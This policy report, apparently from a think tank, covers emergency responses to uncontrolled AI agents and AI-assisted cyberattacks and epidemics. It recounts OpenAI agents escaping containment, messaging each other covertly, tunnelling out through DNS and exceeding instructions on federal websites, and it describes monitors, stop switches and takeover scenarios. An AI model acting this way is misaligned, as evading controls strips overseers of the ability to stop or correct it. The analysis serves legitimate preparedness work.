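How quickly anyone can stop an uncontrolled AI agent depends mostly on where it is running. A developer can halt an agent inside its own systems within a minute of deciding to, and a cloud company can switch off rented servers once someone identifies them. If agents have copied themselves across many networks and countries, no single company or government can stop them, and the remaining options are slow, costly or untested.

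### An agent inside the developer's own systems

In this case the developer can act faster than anyone else because it controls the machines, the model and the logs, but it has to notice the problem first. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they found an internal service that supplied software packages and used it to leave each other messages and get onto the internet. The service failed on 4 July and OpenAI began a security response the next day, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Yet the company discovered the swarm of agents attacking Hugging Face only on 20 July (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026), about two weeks after the service's failure had given it a warning sign.

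OpenAI then stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused for two weeks reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced this pause on 18 August and also attributed it to early evidence suggesting that Astra, a model then in development, might reach the company's highest category of hacking ability. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold.

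The company also tightened its monitoring. If the system detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring needed a lot of computing power, about a fifth as much as the activity it covered.

A month later, on 20 September, an agent got out again. During a search task, it found it could send questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that turns web addresses into the numbers computers use. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of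 its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. It decided not to resume training the model involved.

In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central stop system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system also halts output if it breaks down itself. Researchers do not have to build a stop function into their own programs. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection and continually tests the barriers with its strongest models.

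The table shows roughly how much time these measures would have saved on 20 September, assuming the alert took the full 15 minutes and the new system needs 35 seconds to stop a job.

| Response | From escape to alert | From alert to stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 15 minutes | 153 minutes | 168 minutes |
| Staff use the full 30 minutes to decide | 15 minutes | 30 minutes 35 seconds | About 46 minutes |
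| Staff decide as soon as they acknowledge the alert | 15 minutes | 3 minutes 35 seconds | About 19 minutes |
| The automatic shutdown works | 15 minutes | 35 seconds | About 16 minutes |

Most of the delay came after a person had seen the alert, so a faster switch helps only if staff are ready to use it or the automatic shutdown works. The stop system also covers research jobs. Once OpenAI lets employees use a new model in their daily work, the model can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. The company then relies less on isolation and more on monitoring and the model's training, and an uncontrolled agent could do more damage before anyone stopped it.

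Some testing also happens outside the developer's systems. In August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation after an outside testing company set up the model's internet access incorrectly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). The testing company may have to stop the agent in such cases, so it needs the same switches and on-call staff as the developer.

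A government can do little to speed up a shutdown, but it can check that developers' shutdown systems work. Somani and colleagues, at RAND Europe, recommended in 2025 that developers write escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly. A drill might have exposed the faulty shutdown before September. OpenAI has since argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Officials could ask for a demonstration of the shutdown system in those documents. They could also warn any other organisations an escaped agent may have reached, since a company worried about lawsuits might be slow to do so.

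### What officials knew about OpenAI's incidents

The White House was monitoring the Hugging Face break-in by 23 July, three days after OpenAI discovered the swarm, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026). The FBI declined to comment that day, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). No public record seems to show when OpenAI first told the federal government. Officials may have learned of OpenAI's role from the company directly, from its public statement, or from the investigation that began with Hugging Face's report to law enforcement.

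Other officials became involved after the agents had stopped. By 4 August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to keep all its records, including notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September (Solender and Curi, *Scoop*, 2026), and senators from both parties demanded information (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). These steps could help establish what happened, but they came too late to affect the response.

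On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. In one case they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. The commission said the agents had not accessed any non-public information. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI warned the agencies involved, but it is unclear how long after the incidents. Australia had waited about three months to hear of a similar breach.

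Officials also cannot assume the developer has found everything. Transluce, an independent AI research firm, reported evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions about this. If Transluce was right, a government would have had a better chance of finding this activity by searching for it, or paying outside researchers to search, than by waiting for OpenAI to report it.

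### An agent on rented servers

If an agent is running on rented servers, the cloud company can usually stop it within minutes by shutting down the machines and suspending the customer's account. Finding the right account is harder. A victim sees only the address an attack came from, and a capable agent could hide its real address behind several others. The Hugging Face attack involved compromised accounts on four services, so no single host could have seen all of it.

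The developer may have a second way to stop the agent. Many agents consist of a small program on one server that sends requests to a model on the developer's machines. If the developer cuts off the account, the program stops getting answers. This does not work if the agent runs an open-weight or stolen model on the rented servers. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to soon be about as capable as the models that attacked Hugging Face, so cloud companies, rather than developers, will probably have to stop more of these agents.

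A government can add more here than it can inside a developer's systems. It can contact every large cloud company at once, ask foreign police for help, and settle disputes between a host that wants to delete the agent and investigators who need a copy. It can also help prevent harmful shutdowns. An agent may be using a real customer's hijacked account, and if that customer is a hospital, shutting down the whole account could do more damage than the agent. Someone has to check what else is running on the account before the host shuts it down, ideally while the host blocks the agent's outgoing connections.

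OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require hosts, as well as developers, to secure the systems they control. OpenAI has an interest in sharing this responsibility, but the proposal is sensible. It would be more useful in an emergency if hosts also had to keep staff on call who could isolate a customer's machines at any hour.

Responders may have little time to act. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a short period after a capable AI system has escaped its developer's control but before it has made backup copies, when it still depends on a few machines that someone could identify. Gruetzemacher expects few incidents to involve only two or three data centres, because a system that has spread beyond the first has probably spread much further.

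Better detection would help responders act within that period, but Somani and colleagues found serious gaps. Governments and developers do not agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or what the best warning signs are. Detection relies on developers' own monitoring and pre-release tests, which outsiders seldom check. A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. People can modify and run a copy of an open-weight model without anyone monitoring them. Companies' safety frameworks also differ in how they handle escalation.

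Somani and colleagues write that firewalls and malware scanners remain essential but may not be enough to contain a capable AI system, especially one that gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. They recommend that governments track large computing resources and protect employees who report dangers. An employee's warning could be particularly valuable in the first hours, when the developer may not yet want to admit that it has lost control.

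### Rehearsing a worldwide outbreak

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises are the most detailed public rehearsal of agents spreading across many countries. Smith and colleagues ran the same two-hour exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with 11 to 14 players each time. The third group had 11 analysts and one current or former official, while the fourth had only current and former officials.

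In the first round, the players had to advise the president on the Los Angeles attack, which killed 26 people, without knowing who was behind it. Intelligence reports described similar attacks abroad. The players' advice depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected culprit | Response the players favoured | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Adversary |
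| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful partner |
| An uncontrolled AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to keep the agent from spreading | Essential partner |

The players could not hedge by choosing all three, because a rapid mobilisation against China would make it very hard to get China's help locking down networks. Fear of further attacks also made them favour more aggressive action, even if disruptive. A wrong guess in the first days could therefore do lasting harm.

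They did find some actions that seemed right whoever was responsible. These were to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" options, which is slightly too generous, because isolating an uncompromised data centre still cuts off its customers. But officials can reverse that mistake, unlike an attack on another country.

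In the second round, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and nobody knows what they want. Players in all four runs wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. They asked for a way to capture and study a copy of the agent, and for experts who could judge its goals. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far.

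Players in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the phone and internet systems that officials would use to organise a response. This would undermine nearly every other part of the plan, including contact with cloud companies and foreign governments. Governments already keep some secure communication systems for war, but staff working overnight at a cloud company may not be able to use them.

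Like any tabletop exercise, the four runs cannot show how likely such an outbreak is or whether the players' preferred actions would work. The players also had to improvise without a prepared plan or working attribution tools, so the runs cannot show whether these would have helped. Smith and colleagues suggest testing them in later runs.

The choice of players is another limitation. RAND invited current officials from the departments of War, State, Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. The list does not include Homeland Security, which would provide much of the technical help through CISA. The outside analysts came from universities and think tanks, so apparently no one taking part worked for an AI developer or a cloud company. Those companies would have to carry out many of the decisions, and their engineers might have quickly told the players which ones were impossible.

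### Shutting down part of the infrastructure

Players in all four runs wanted to switch off only the systems most at risk, but they doubted that the government could do this. They did not know which robots and control systems were in use across the country or which were most vulnerable, so they fell back on Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors. That list includes water supply, for example, but does not show which pumping stations to disconnect.

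A targeted shutdown would need an up-to-date register of important systems, contacts at the companies that make and run them, and an estimate of what else would stop working. Staff would also need a way to run essential services by hand. Some players wanted physical switches, because an agent that had taken over a machine could ignore an instruction sent over the network. Many of the machines come from abroad, so foreign manufacturers would have to cooperate.

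Shutdown switches create their own risk, because an attacker who took control of a networked switch could turn off thousands of machines at once. Players in two of the runs raised concerns about security and civil rights. A local switch that someone has to operate in person is safer but slower. The delay may be acceptable for a few thousand large facilities, but nobody could visit millions of vehicles and household robots in time.

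### Automatic cut-offs and deliberate escalation

Gruetzemacher's framework for matching the response to the incident covers only extreme cases, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. If control cannot be regained, a response plan is useless, and governments can only try to prevent the situation by making infrastructure harder to take over. Where regaining control is possible but extremely costly, Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents, such as AI systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, from cases in which an AI system deliberately resists control.

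Governments should respond to accidents with circuit breakers, which cut a connection automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear plants have systems that shut down a reactor within seconds. If an AI system resists control, officials should instead escalate deliberately, authorising each step and keeping it in place until they have verified that the danger is over.

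| Class | What the incident justifies | Response to an accident | Response to an AI system that resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Measures at a single facility | Automatic cut-offs and mandatory human approval | Closer monitoring and isolation of the system |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdown orders and separation of parts of the national network | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power and international action |
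| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns across several countries | Shutdown of power and industrial production |

OpenAI's new stop system resembles a Class 0 circuit breaker. It also follows Gruetzemacher's rule that a broken circuit breaker should leave the system disconnected. That rule suits a research job that nobody outside the company depends on, but it is harder to apply to a model that hospitals use, because every fault in the circuit breaker would interrupt their work.

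The division between accidents and resistance may be difficult to use in the first hours, because officials would see the behaviour long before they understood its cause. OpenAI's agents were looking for the solution to a test, which suggests an accident, but they also evaded their controls and left each other messages. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside the framework, but says that a Class 2 shutdown requires extremely high confidence, which officials may be unlikely to get quickly. A government would probably have to start with measures that suit both explanations, such as isolating the affected machines.

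The framework is more helpful on how an emergency ends. Containment only keeps the agents from operating freely. If officials reconnect the networks while hidden copies remain, the agents can start again, perhaps having learned from the first attempt. Gruetzemacher therefore separates containment from neutralisation, which means removing the remaining threat, and suggests bringing machines back in a restricted "safe mode" for checks. No US plan specifies who would decide that these checks were complete. Officials would face strong pressure to reconnect early, since every extra day offline would harm businesses and patients.

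### Last-resort options

In 2025, Michael Vermeer of RAND examined what could be done if AI agents had already spread worldwide. Gruetzemacher describes three options from that study: specialised AI systems that would hunt the agents or compete with them for computing resources, a shutdown of the global internet, and electromagnetic pulses that would disable electronics over large areas.

The specialised AI systems would do the least direct damage, but they are hypothetical. A system built to hunt rogue agents might need nearly as much freedom as the agents themselves, so it too could escape control. Vermeer was also unsure whether programs designed to use up the agents' computing resources could compete with them effectively.

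A complete internet shutdown would be particularly difficult. Thousands of companies and many governments control parts of the network, and some might refuse to disconnect. A partial shutdown could slow the agents and allow time for other measures, but the agents would probably keep spreading in places that stayed connected. The shutdown would also disrupt payments, hospital records, food deliveries and the communications that responders need.

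Electromagnetic pulses would be worse. They could not target the agents' machines without also hitting those that keep people alive, and they might destroy equipment that would take years to replace. Using them over another country without its consent could start a war. Gruetzemacher warns that widespread infrastructure shutdowns could disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people, and treats them as a last resort against an imminent loss of human control. None of these options can replace stopping an agent while it is still on a few servers.

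Gruetzemacher argues that governments should therefore invest in resilience, including food reserves, medicine supplies and backup power. These would reduce the harm from a shutdown, and leaders who expected less harm would be more willing to order one in time. But they might also be quicker to order an unnecessary shutdown.

### Is this too speculative to plan for?

Sceptics can point out that no known agent has spread across many countries and resisted removal. The Hugging Face agents caused damage, but the two companies stopped them without switching off any public infrastructure. President Trump considers fears about AI overblown, according to Condon. In *The Real Lesson of OpenAI's 'Rogue' Agent Isn't Alignment*, Komaitis (2026) accepts that questions about alignment and containment matter but warns that they may distract from a more important lesson of the break-in. Smith and colleagues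 themselves call human-level general AI hypothetical and say it is unclear how a loss of control might occur.

Hardware requirements also support the sceptics. A model as large as the biggest open-weight ones needs at least 20 specialised chips, so copies would have to run in data centres rather than on home computers, and the data centres' owners might notice unpaid bills or missing capacity. This makes a worldwide outbreak of the most capable models less likely than the RAND script implies. The argument is weaker for smaller models. Gruetzemacher describes a swarm of individually unsophisticated agents, spread over cloud servers and household devices, that would be hard to remove because there were so many.

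Money is limited too, and CISA is trying to replace the staff it has lost. Anyone planning for a worldwide outbreak is unavailable to help a water company fix ordinary security flaws. The sceptics would probably be right to oppose planning for uncontrolled agents if it meant building a separate system.

The best argument for preparing is that most of the necessary measures are also useful in other emergencies. A water company that can run its pumps by hand is better prepared for Russian hackers, criminals demanding a ransom or a failed software update. A register of data centres that lists a contact who can be reached at night would help after a theft of model weights. Backup communications would be valuable in any large cyberattack, and so would the stronger infrastructure defences that the RAND players favoured regardless of who was responsible.

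This reply does not justify everything on the players' list. An AI system that hunts other AI systems, or a team that studies the psychology of rogue agents, would help little against a ransomware gang. Governments could limit that work to research and small exercises for now, and spend most of the money on preparations worth having even if no agent ever spread beyond its developer's control.

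## What changes when a cyberattack or an epidemic is made with AI's help?

Most of the response to a cyberattack or an epidemic stays the same when the attackers had AI's help. Staff at a hacked hospital still have to disconnect machines and restore data, and doctors still treat an infection based on its effects on the patient. AI changes the response to cyberattacks mainly because attackers can use it to hit more victims at once than the available specialists can help. In an epidemic, AI's involvement matters mostly to the investigators who have to find whoever made the pathogen and stop them from releasing another.

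### How AI changes the scale of cyberattacks

Attackers' goals will probably stay the same, but AI is highly likely to let them work faster and on a larger scale, according to *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026). The paper is from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that helps organisations deal with cyberattacks.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest how little human effort such attacks could require. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without human help. Nobody had deliberately planted a way in, and the network was more secure than the small one that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had defeated in April. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the results for each model.

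| Model | Successful runs | Median cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | About $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11, plus one that an unrelated fault cut short | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's decision to give the model its highest cyber rating, "Critical". OpenAI says one way for a model to reach that rating is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

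The test conditions favoured the models. The institute switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, and it was smaller than most company networks. A set-up error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, though they still had no login details. The tests therefore cannot show whether a model could get into a real company unnoticed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing company Irregular, reports a similar jump in ability but also many failures. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

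Even so, the costs should worry emergency planners. At the median price, $100,000 would pay for almost 600 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. Many would probably fail against a network with alert staff, but money would no longer limit a criminal group to a few targets. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind on hacking, as the institute has estimated, anyone will be able to download a model this capable by about the middle of 2027.

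A real campaign in 2025 had already shown that such an operation needs few people. In November, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations and had got into a small number of them. The company estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in for only a handful of decisions in each intrusion. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found passwords that did not work. This account comes only from Anthropic, which published few technical details that others could use to check it.

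Evidence of a wider increase took another year to appear. In September 2026, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but officials had not seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents. One of the tools was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said the tools exploited familiar weaknesses and were easy to detect, though future ones might be stealthier. It thought ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

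More cyberattacks would not necessarily cause a national emergency. Sulmeyer (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations, and expects AI to change some of the reasons for this more than others. But a government could still face hundreds of moderately serious incidents in the same week, and its cyber plans work best when it faces only a few at a time.

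### Triage, patching, isolation and recovery

Triage means deciding which victims to help first. The time it takes to reach everyone depends on a simple ratio:

weeks needed = victims ÷ (teams × victims each team can help in a week)

Suppose 300 organisations ask for help at once, and the government and its contractors have 20 teams that each need a week per victim. Helping everyone would take 15 weeks, or seven and a half with twice as many teams. But if written instructions or a simple repair tool were enough for 200 of the victims, the original 20 teams could help the rest in five weeks. Sorting victims by the help they need may therefore save more time than hiring, and it is quicker to arrange.

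Officials also have to notice that the incidents are connected. The 2016 US cyber directive lets them treat a group of related incidents as one significant incident, even if none would qualify alone. It is less clear whether attacks by 50 criminal groups separately using the same free AI tool would count as related. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes that CISA design a national system for tracking breaches, which would help officials spot similar attacks and decide what to fix first. CSIS is particularly concerned about small businesses, local utilities and the volunteers who maintain open-source software, because they have the least money and expertise.

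The supply of software fixes has grown faster than many organisations' ability to install them. In November 2026 the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, said that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, had received fixes for more than a thousand weaknesses in one month (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). AI can help write fixes too, but someone has to test them. CSIS cites warnings that AI-generated code introduces new weaknesses in more than 10 per cent of cases.

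After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to install fixes within hours and to connect fewer systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A company can often fix its email server that quickly, but a water utility usually can't do the same for the computers that control its pumps, because a faulty fix could interrupt the supply and engineers may need weeks to test it. Disconnecting such systems from the internet is more useful in an emergency because it does not require new software.

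An attack's speed causes the most trouble when defenders need to isolate machines. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run would fit between the end of one working day and the start of the next. If the only person who can disconnect a server is asleep, the intruder could have the whole network by morning. Automatic isolation would be faster, but Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warns that autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Attackers can also tolerate more errors than defenders. If an attacker's AI agent crashes a machine, the attacker can move on to another target, but a hospital may lose its patient monitors if its defensive agent disconnects the wrong machine.

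Organisations could reduce this problem by deciding beforehand which devices software may disconnect without human approval. Office laptops are a sensible place to start, but a person on call should probably decide whether to disconnect equipment that keeps patients alive or water flowing.

Recovery will remain slow however the attack was carried out. Criminals locked the computers of Ireland's public health service in May 2021 and handed over the decryption key within a week. The service still took about four months to restore all its servers, according to a review it commissioned from the consultancy PwC. Staff had to clean each system before reconnecting it. If a hundred hospitals had needed the same work at once, they would have competed for the same specialist firms. Tested backups that intruders cannot reach over the network would shorten the wait, but each organisation has to make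 them before an attack.

### What only the developer can add

If the attackers used a model running on a developer's servers, the developer's records can show what they asked the model to do, which other organisations they were targeting and how they paid. In the 2025 campaign, Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified victims and gave information to the authorities. An organisation that had noticed nothing could have learned of the intrusion from Anthropic's notice.

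These records have limits. The NCSC says many attackers use cheap open-weight models or buy access from illegal resellers. Open-weight models leave no records with the developer. A reseller's account is in the reseller's name, not the attacker's, although suspending it could cut off many attackers at once. Under some business contracts, the developer also does not keep the customer's conversations.

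A government that relies on these records will see only what the company has found and chosen to share. Shamir and colleagues observed the same problem in the European exercises. Investigators should therefore ask for the original records as well as the company's summary. They also need to coordinate with the company on when to suspend an account, because banning it before copying its history could lose the list of other targets.

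Suspending accounts matters even if the model refuses most harmful requests. OpenAI reports that when testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden hacking help, it refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have nearly a 60 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. One answer is not a working attack, but because repeated attempts can succeed, a developer has to monitor the whole account as well as each request. OpenAI applies stricter limits to users it considers high-risk and monitors more of their activity.

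The developer can also lend its best models to the defenders. Safety filters often hinder defenders' work, as Hugging Face's investigators found in July. In August, OpenAI offered vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol after many had complained of refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Government responders have not always had priority. In April, the National Security Agency and CAISI had access to Mythos Preview, but CISA did not (Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026)). Before an emergency, CISA's staff should get approved accounts on several developers' models and practice using them.

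### Detecting and treating an engineered disease

An epidemic that someone started with AI's help would probably be detected in the same way as any other. A doctor might report several patients with an unusual illness, or a laboratory might find something unexpected in a sample or in sewage. Investigators might suspect a deliberate release if people fell ill in several distant cities without having travelled or met. None of these signs would reveal whether AI was involved. Investigators may be able to tell from a pathogen's genes that someone altered it, but not whether a chatbot explained how.

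Early detection is valuable for the same reason whether a virus is natural or made with AI's help: cases multiply. If the number of infections doubles every *d* days, finding the outbreak *T* days earlier divides the number of people infected by then by 2^(T/d). With a doubling time of five days, finding it ten days earlier means a quarter as many infections when the response begins, and 15 days earlier means an eighth.

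The next step is to identify the pathogen. Laboratories can usually read its genetic sequence within days of getting a good sample. Routine tests are designed for known diseases and might miss an unfamiliar one, whether it came from an animal or a laboratory. Public health agencies therefore also need laboratories that can search a sample for any pathogen. Scientists could start this work without the maker's design files, and could compare the files with the sample if investigators found them.

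Doctors can treat patients without knowing who made the pathogen. They support a patient's breathing, keep the infection from spreading on the ward, and use drugs that laboratory tests show to be effective. An engineered pathogen might resist the usual drugs, but natural ones sometimes do too, and doctors would find the resistance with the same tests.

Vaccines also depend more on the pathogen than on its origin. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and American researchers gave a volunteer the first dose of an experimental vaccine in March. The US government authorised a vaccine in December. Most of those eleven months went on trials and manufacturing, so even if an AI developer had held records about the virus's design, they would have saved little time.

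### Finding the maker and preventing a second attack

The investigation differs from that of a natural epidemic because whoever made the pathogen may have more of it. The FBI would lead the investigation while health officials dealt with the epidemic, and the two would need to share samples and interview many of the same people. Patients might tell a nurse where they had been but refuse to tell a police officer, so joint teams need to agree beforehand who asks which questions and who may see the answers.

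The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States, show how hard it can be to trace a biological attack. The FBI first focused publicly on a scientist who turned out to be innocent. It closed the case only in 2010, after concluding that another scientist, who had died in 2008, was responsible. In 2011 a National Research Council panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from.

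A developer's records could give investigators leads that laboratory analysis can't. They might connect a suspect to detailed questions about the same pathogen, or show that the suspect was also asking about another. The developer could search for other accounts that had made similar requests, suspend them and tell the FBI. It could then find out how the suspect got past its safeguards and fix the weakness before anyone else used it. Knowing about AI's role could help prevent a second attack mainly in these ways.

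The search would also turn up students, doctors and novelists who had asked about the same disease for good reasons, especially once it was in the news. A question to a chatbot is weak evidence that someone made a weapon, so investigators would need to combine it with other evidence, such as purchases of laboratory equipment or synthetic DNA. If the suspect had used an open-weight model at home, the only record of the questions might be on the suspect's computer.

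### How much would AI have helped?

Investigators will have to judge whether a suspect could have made the pathogen with a model's advice. The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). In summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models, and the other could use only ordinary internet resources.

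AI made no significant difference to whether people completed the core set of tasks. About 5 per cent of the AI group (roughly four people) completed them, compared with about 7 per cent of the other group (roughly five people). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but not by enough to rule out chance.

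The result suggests that reading good instructions does not replace practice with laboratory equipment. It is less informative about trained biologists, who already have that practice and may need advice on only one difficult step. The models are also more than a year old, and their successors are far more capable.

Developers rate those successors more cautiously than the trial alone would suggest. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, which covers help with known weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers help with novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the second judgement but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability in advance.

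These ratings are consistent with the trial, because a developer may adopt safeguards when it cannot rule out that a model would help, while a positive trial result requires evidence that it did help. Police should not treat either as proof about a particular suspect. A model with a high rating may have given the suspect no useful advice, and a suspect with no training may have acted without an expert accomplice, despite the trial's result.

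### RAND's Viral Uplift exercises

RAND has rehearsed an AI-related pandemic more often than it has rehearsed uncontrolled AI agents. In April 2026, Shenk, Smith and colleagues reported on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, called Viral Uplift, someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, causing a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to get similar weapons.

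The participants' advice depended on how they answered four questions:

- Does AI make existing biological threats somewhat worse, or does it change them completely?
- Is it more useful to restrict AI models or to pursue the people likely to misuse them?
- What would justify escalation, and what would deter other countries?
- How much scientific and commercial progress should the country give up for security?

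The first disagreement greatly affects how governments should budget. If AI only makes known threats somewhat more likely, governments can expand the laboratories and stockpiles they already have. If it lets many groups create new diseases, stockpiles for particular diseases will be less useful, and governments will need ways to develop drugs and vaccines for whatever appears. The second disagreement depends partly on the model, because governments have little choice but to concentrate on people and materials when a model's weights are open.

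An accidental release makes the third question especially hard, because the country responsible may have broken international law by building the weapon but never meant to attack anyone. Retaliating could end the cooperation of the scientists who know most about the virus, while doing nothing might encourage other governments in the race. Restricting biological AI models could also slow vaccine research, which is a more immediate version of the fourth question.

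Despite these disagreements, participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. They also wanted governments to monitor who was trying to acquire the weapons and to strengthen intelligence and counter-intelligence. Unlike the other proposals, biological surveillance would help whether AI was a small or a large part of the danger, and also in a natural epidemic, the kind governments have faced most often.

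### Comparing the two responses

The two kinds of attack put pressure on different people and leave different amounts of time to act.

| | AI-assisted cyberattack | AI-assisted epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the first decisions | Minutes to hours | Days, although infections keep multiplying |
| Likely shortage | People who can investigate and clean networks | Hospital staff, tests, drugs and vaccines |
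| Signs that AI was involved | Often visible in the speed and pattern of the intruder's actions | Possibly none in the pathogen itself |
| The developer's most urgent task | Stop the attackers' access and warn other targets | Preserve records and look for the maker |

Responders to a cyberattack should call the developer as soon as they suspect its model is involved, because the attackers may still be using it. In an epidemic, the attackers may have finished with the model months before the first patient fell ill. Calling the developer an hour earlier would make little difference to the patients, but the investigation could depend on how far back the developer's records go. A developer that deletes conversations after 30 days could help with most cyberattacks in progress but have no relevant records left after a biological attack.

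Keeping everyone's conversations for years would seriously intrude on privacy and give hackers another target. Developers could instead keep only the conversations that their safety systems flag as possible help with biological weapons, and limit who may read them. This would miss anyone clever enough to avoid being flagged, who may be the person investigators most want to find.

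## Where would technical expertise come from, and how far can it be trusted?

Most of the people who could examine a misbehaving frontier model work for the companies that build such models. The US and British governments have small teams of their own, which usually see a new model only because its developer agrees to show it. In a crisis, officials would have to borrow experts quickly, and some of them would come from the company under investigation.

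### The government's own examiners

Officials in Washington would probably call CAISI first. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, put its staff at slightly more than 20 in November 2025, including specialists in machine learning, cybersecurity and biosecurity. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. A team of 20 could fill four or five desks if everyone dropped their other work and nobody took leave.

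CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, including part of a loan from a government technology fund, according to the think tank IFP. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year for each technical employee, that would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computers. IFP thinks CAISI needs $84 million a year to do all its tasks under the AI Action Plan. The administration has requested $27 million for 2027.

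The UK AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI, though CAISI may have reported some privately. CAISI also has trouble getting the US government to listen to it. It appears to have tested Anthropic's newest model days before the export-control order in June, but Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision.

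CAISI has also had an unsettled year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that one director lasted only days in April and the next resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute now also runs CAISI. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The center no longer publishes its test results.

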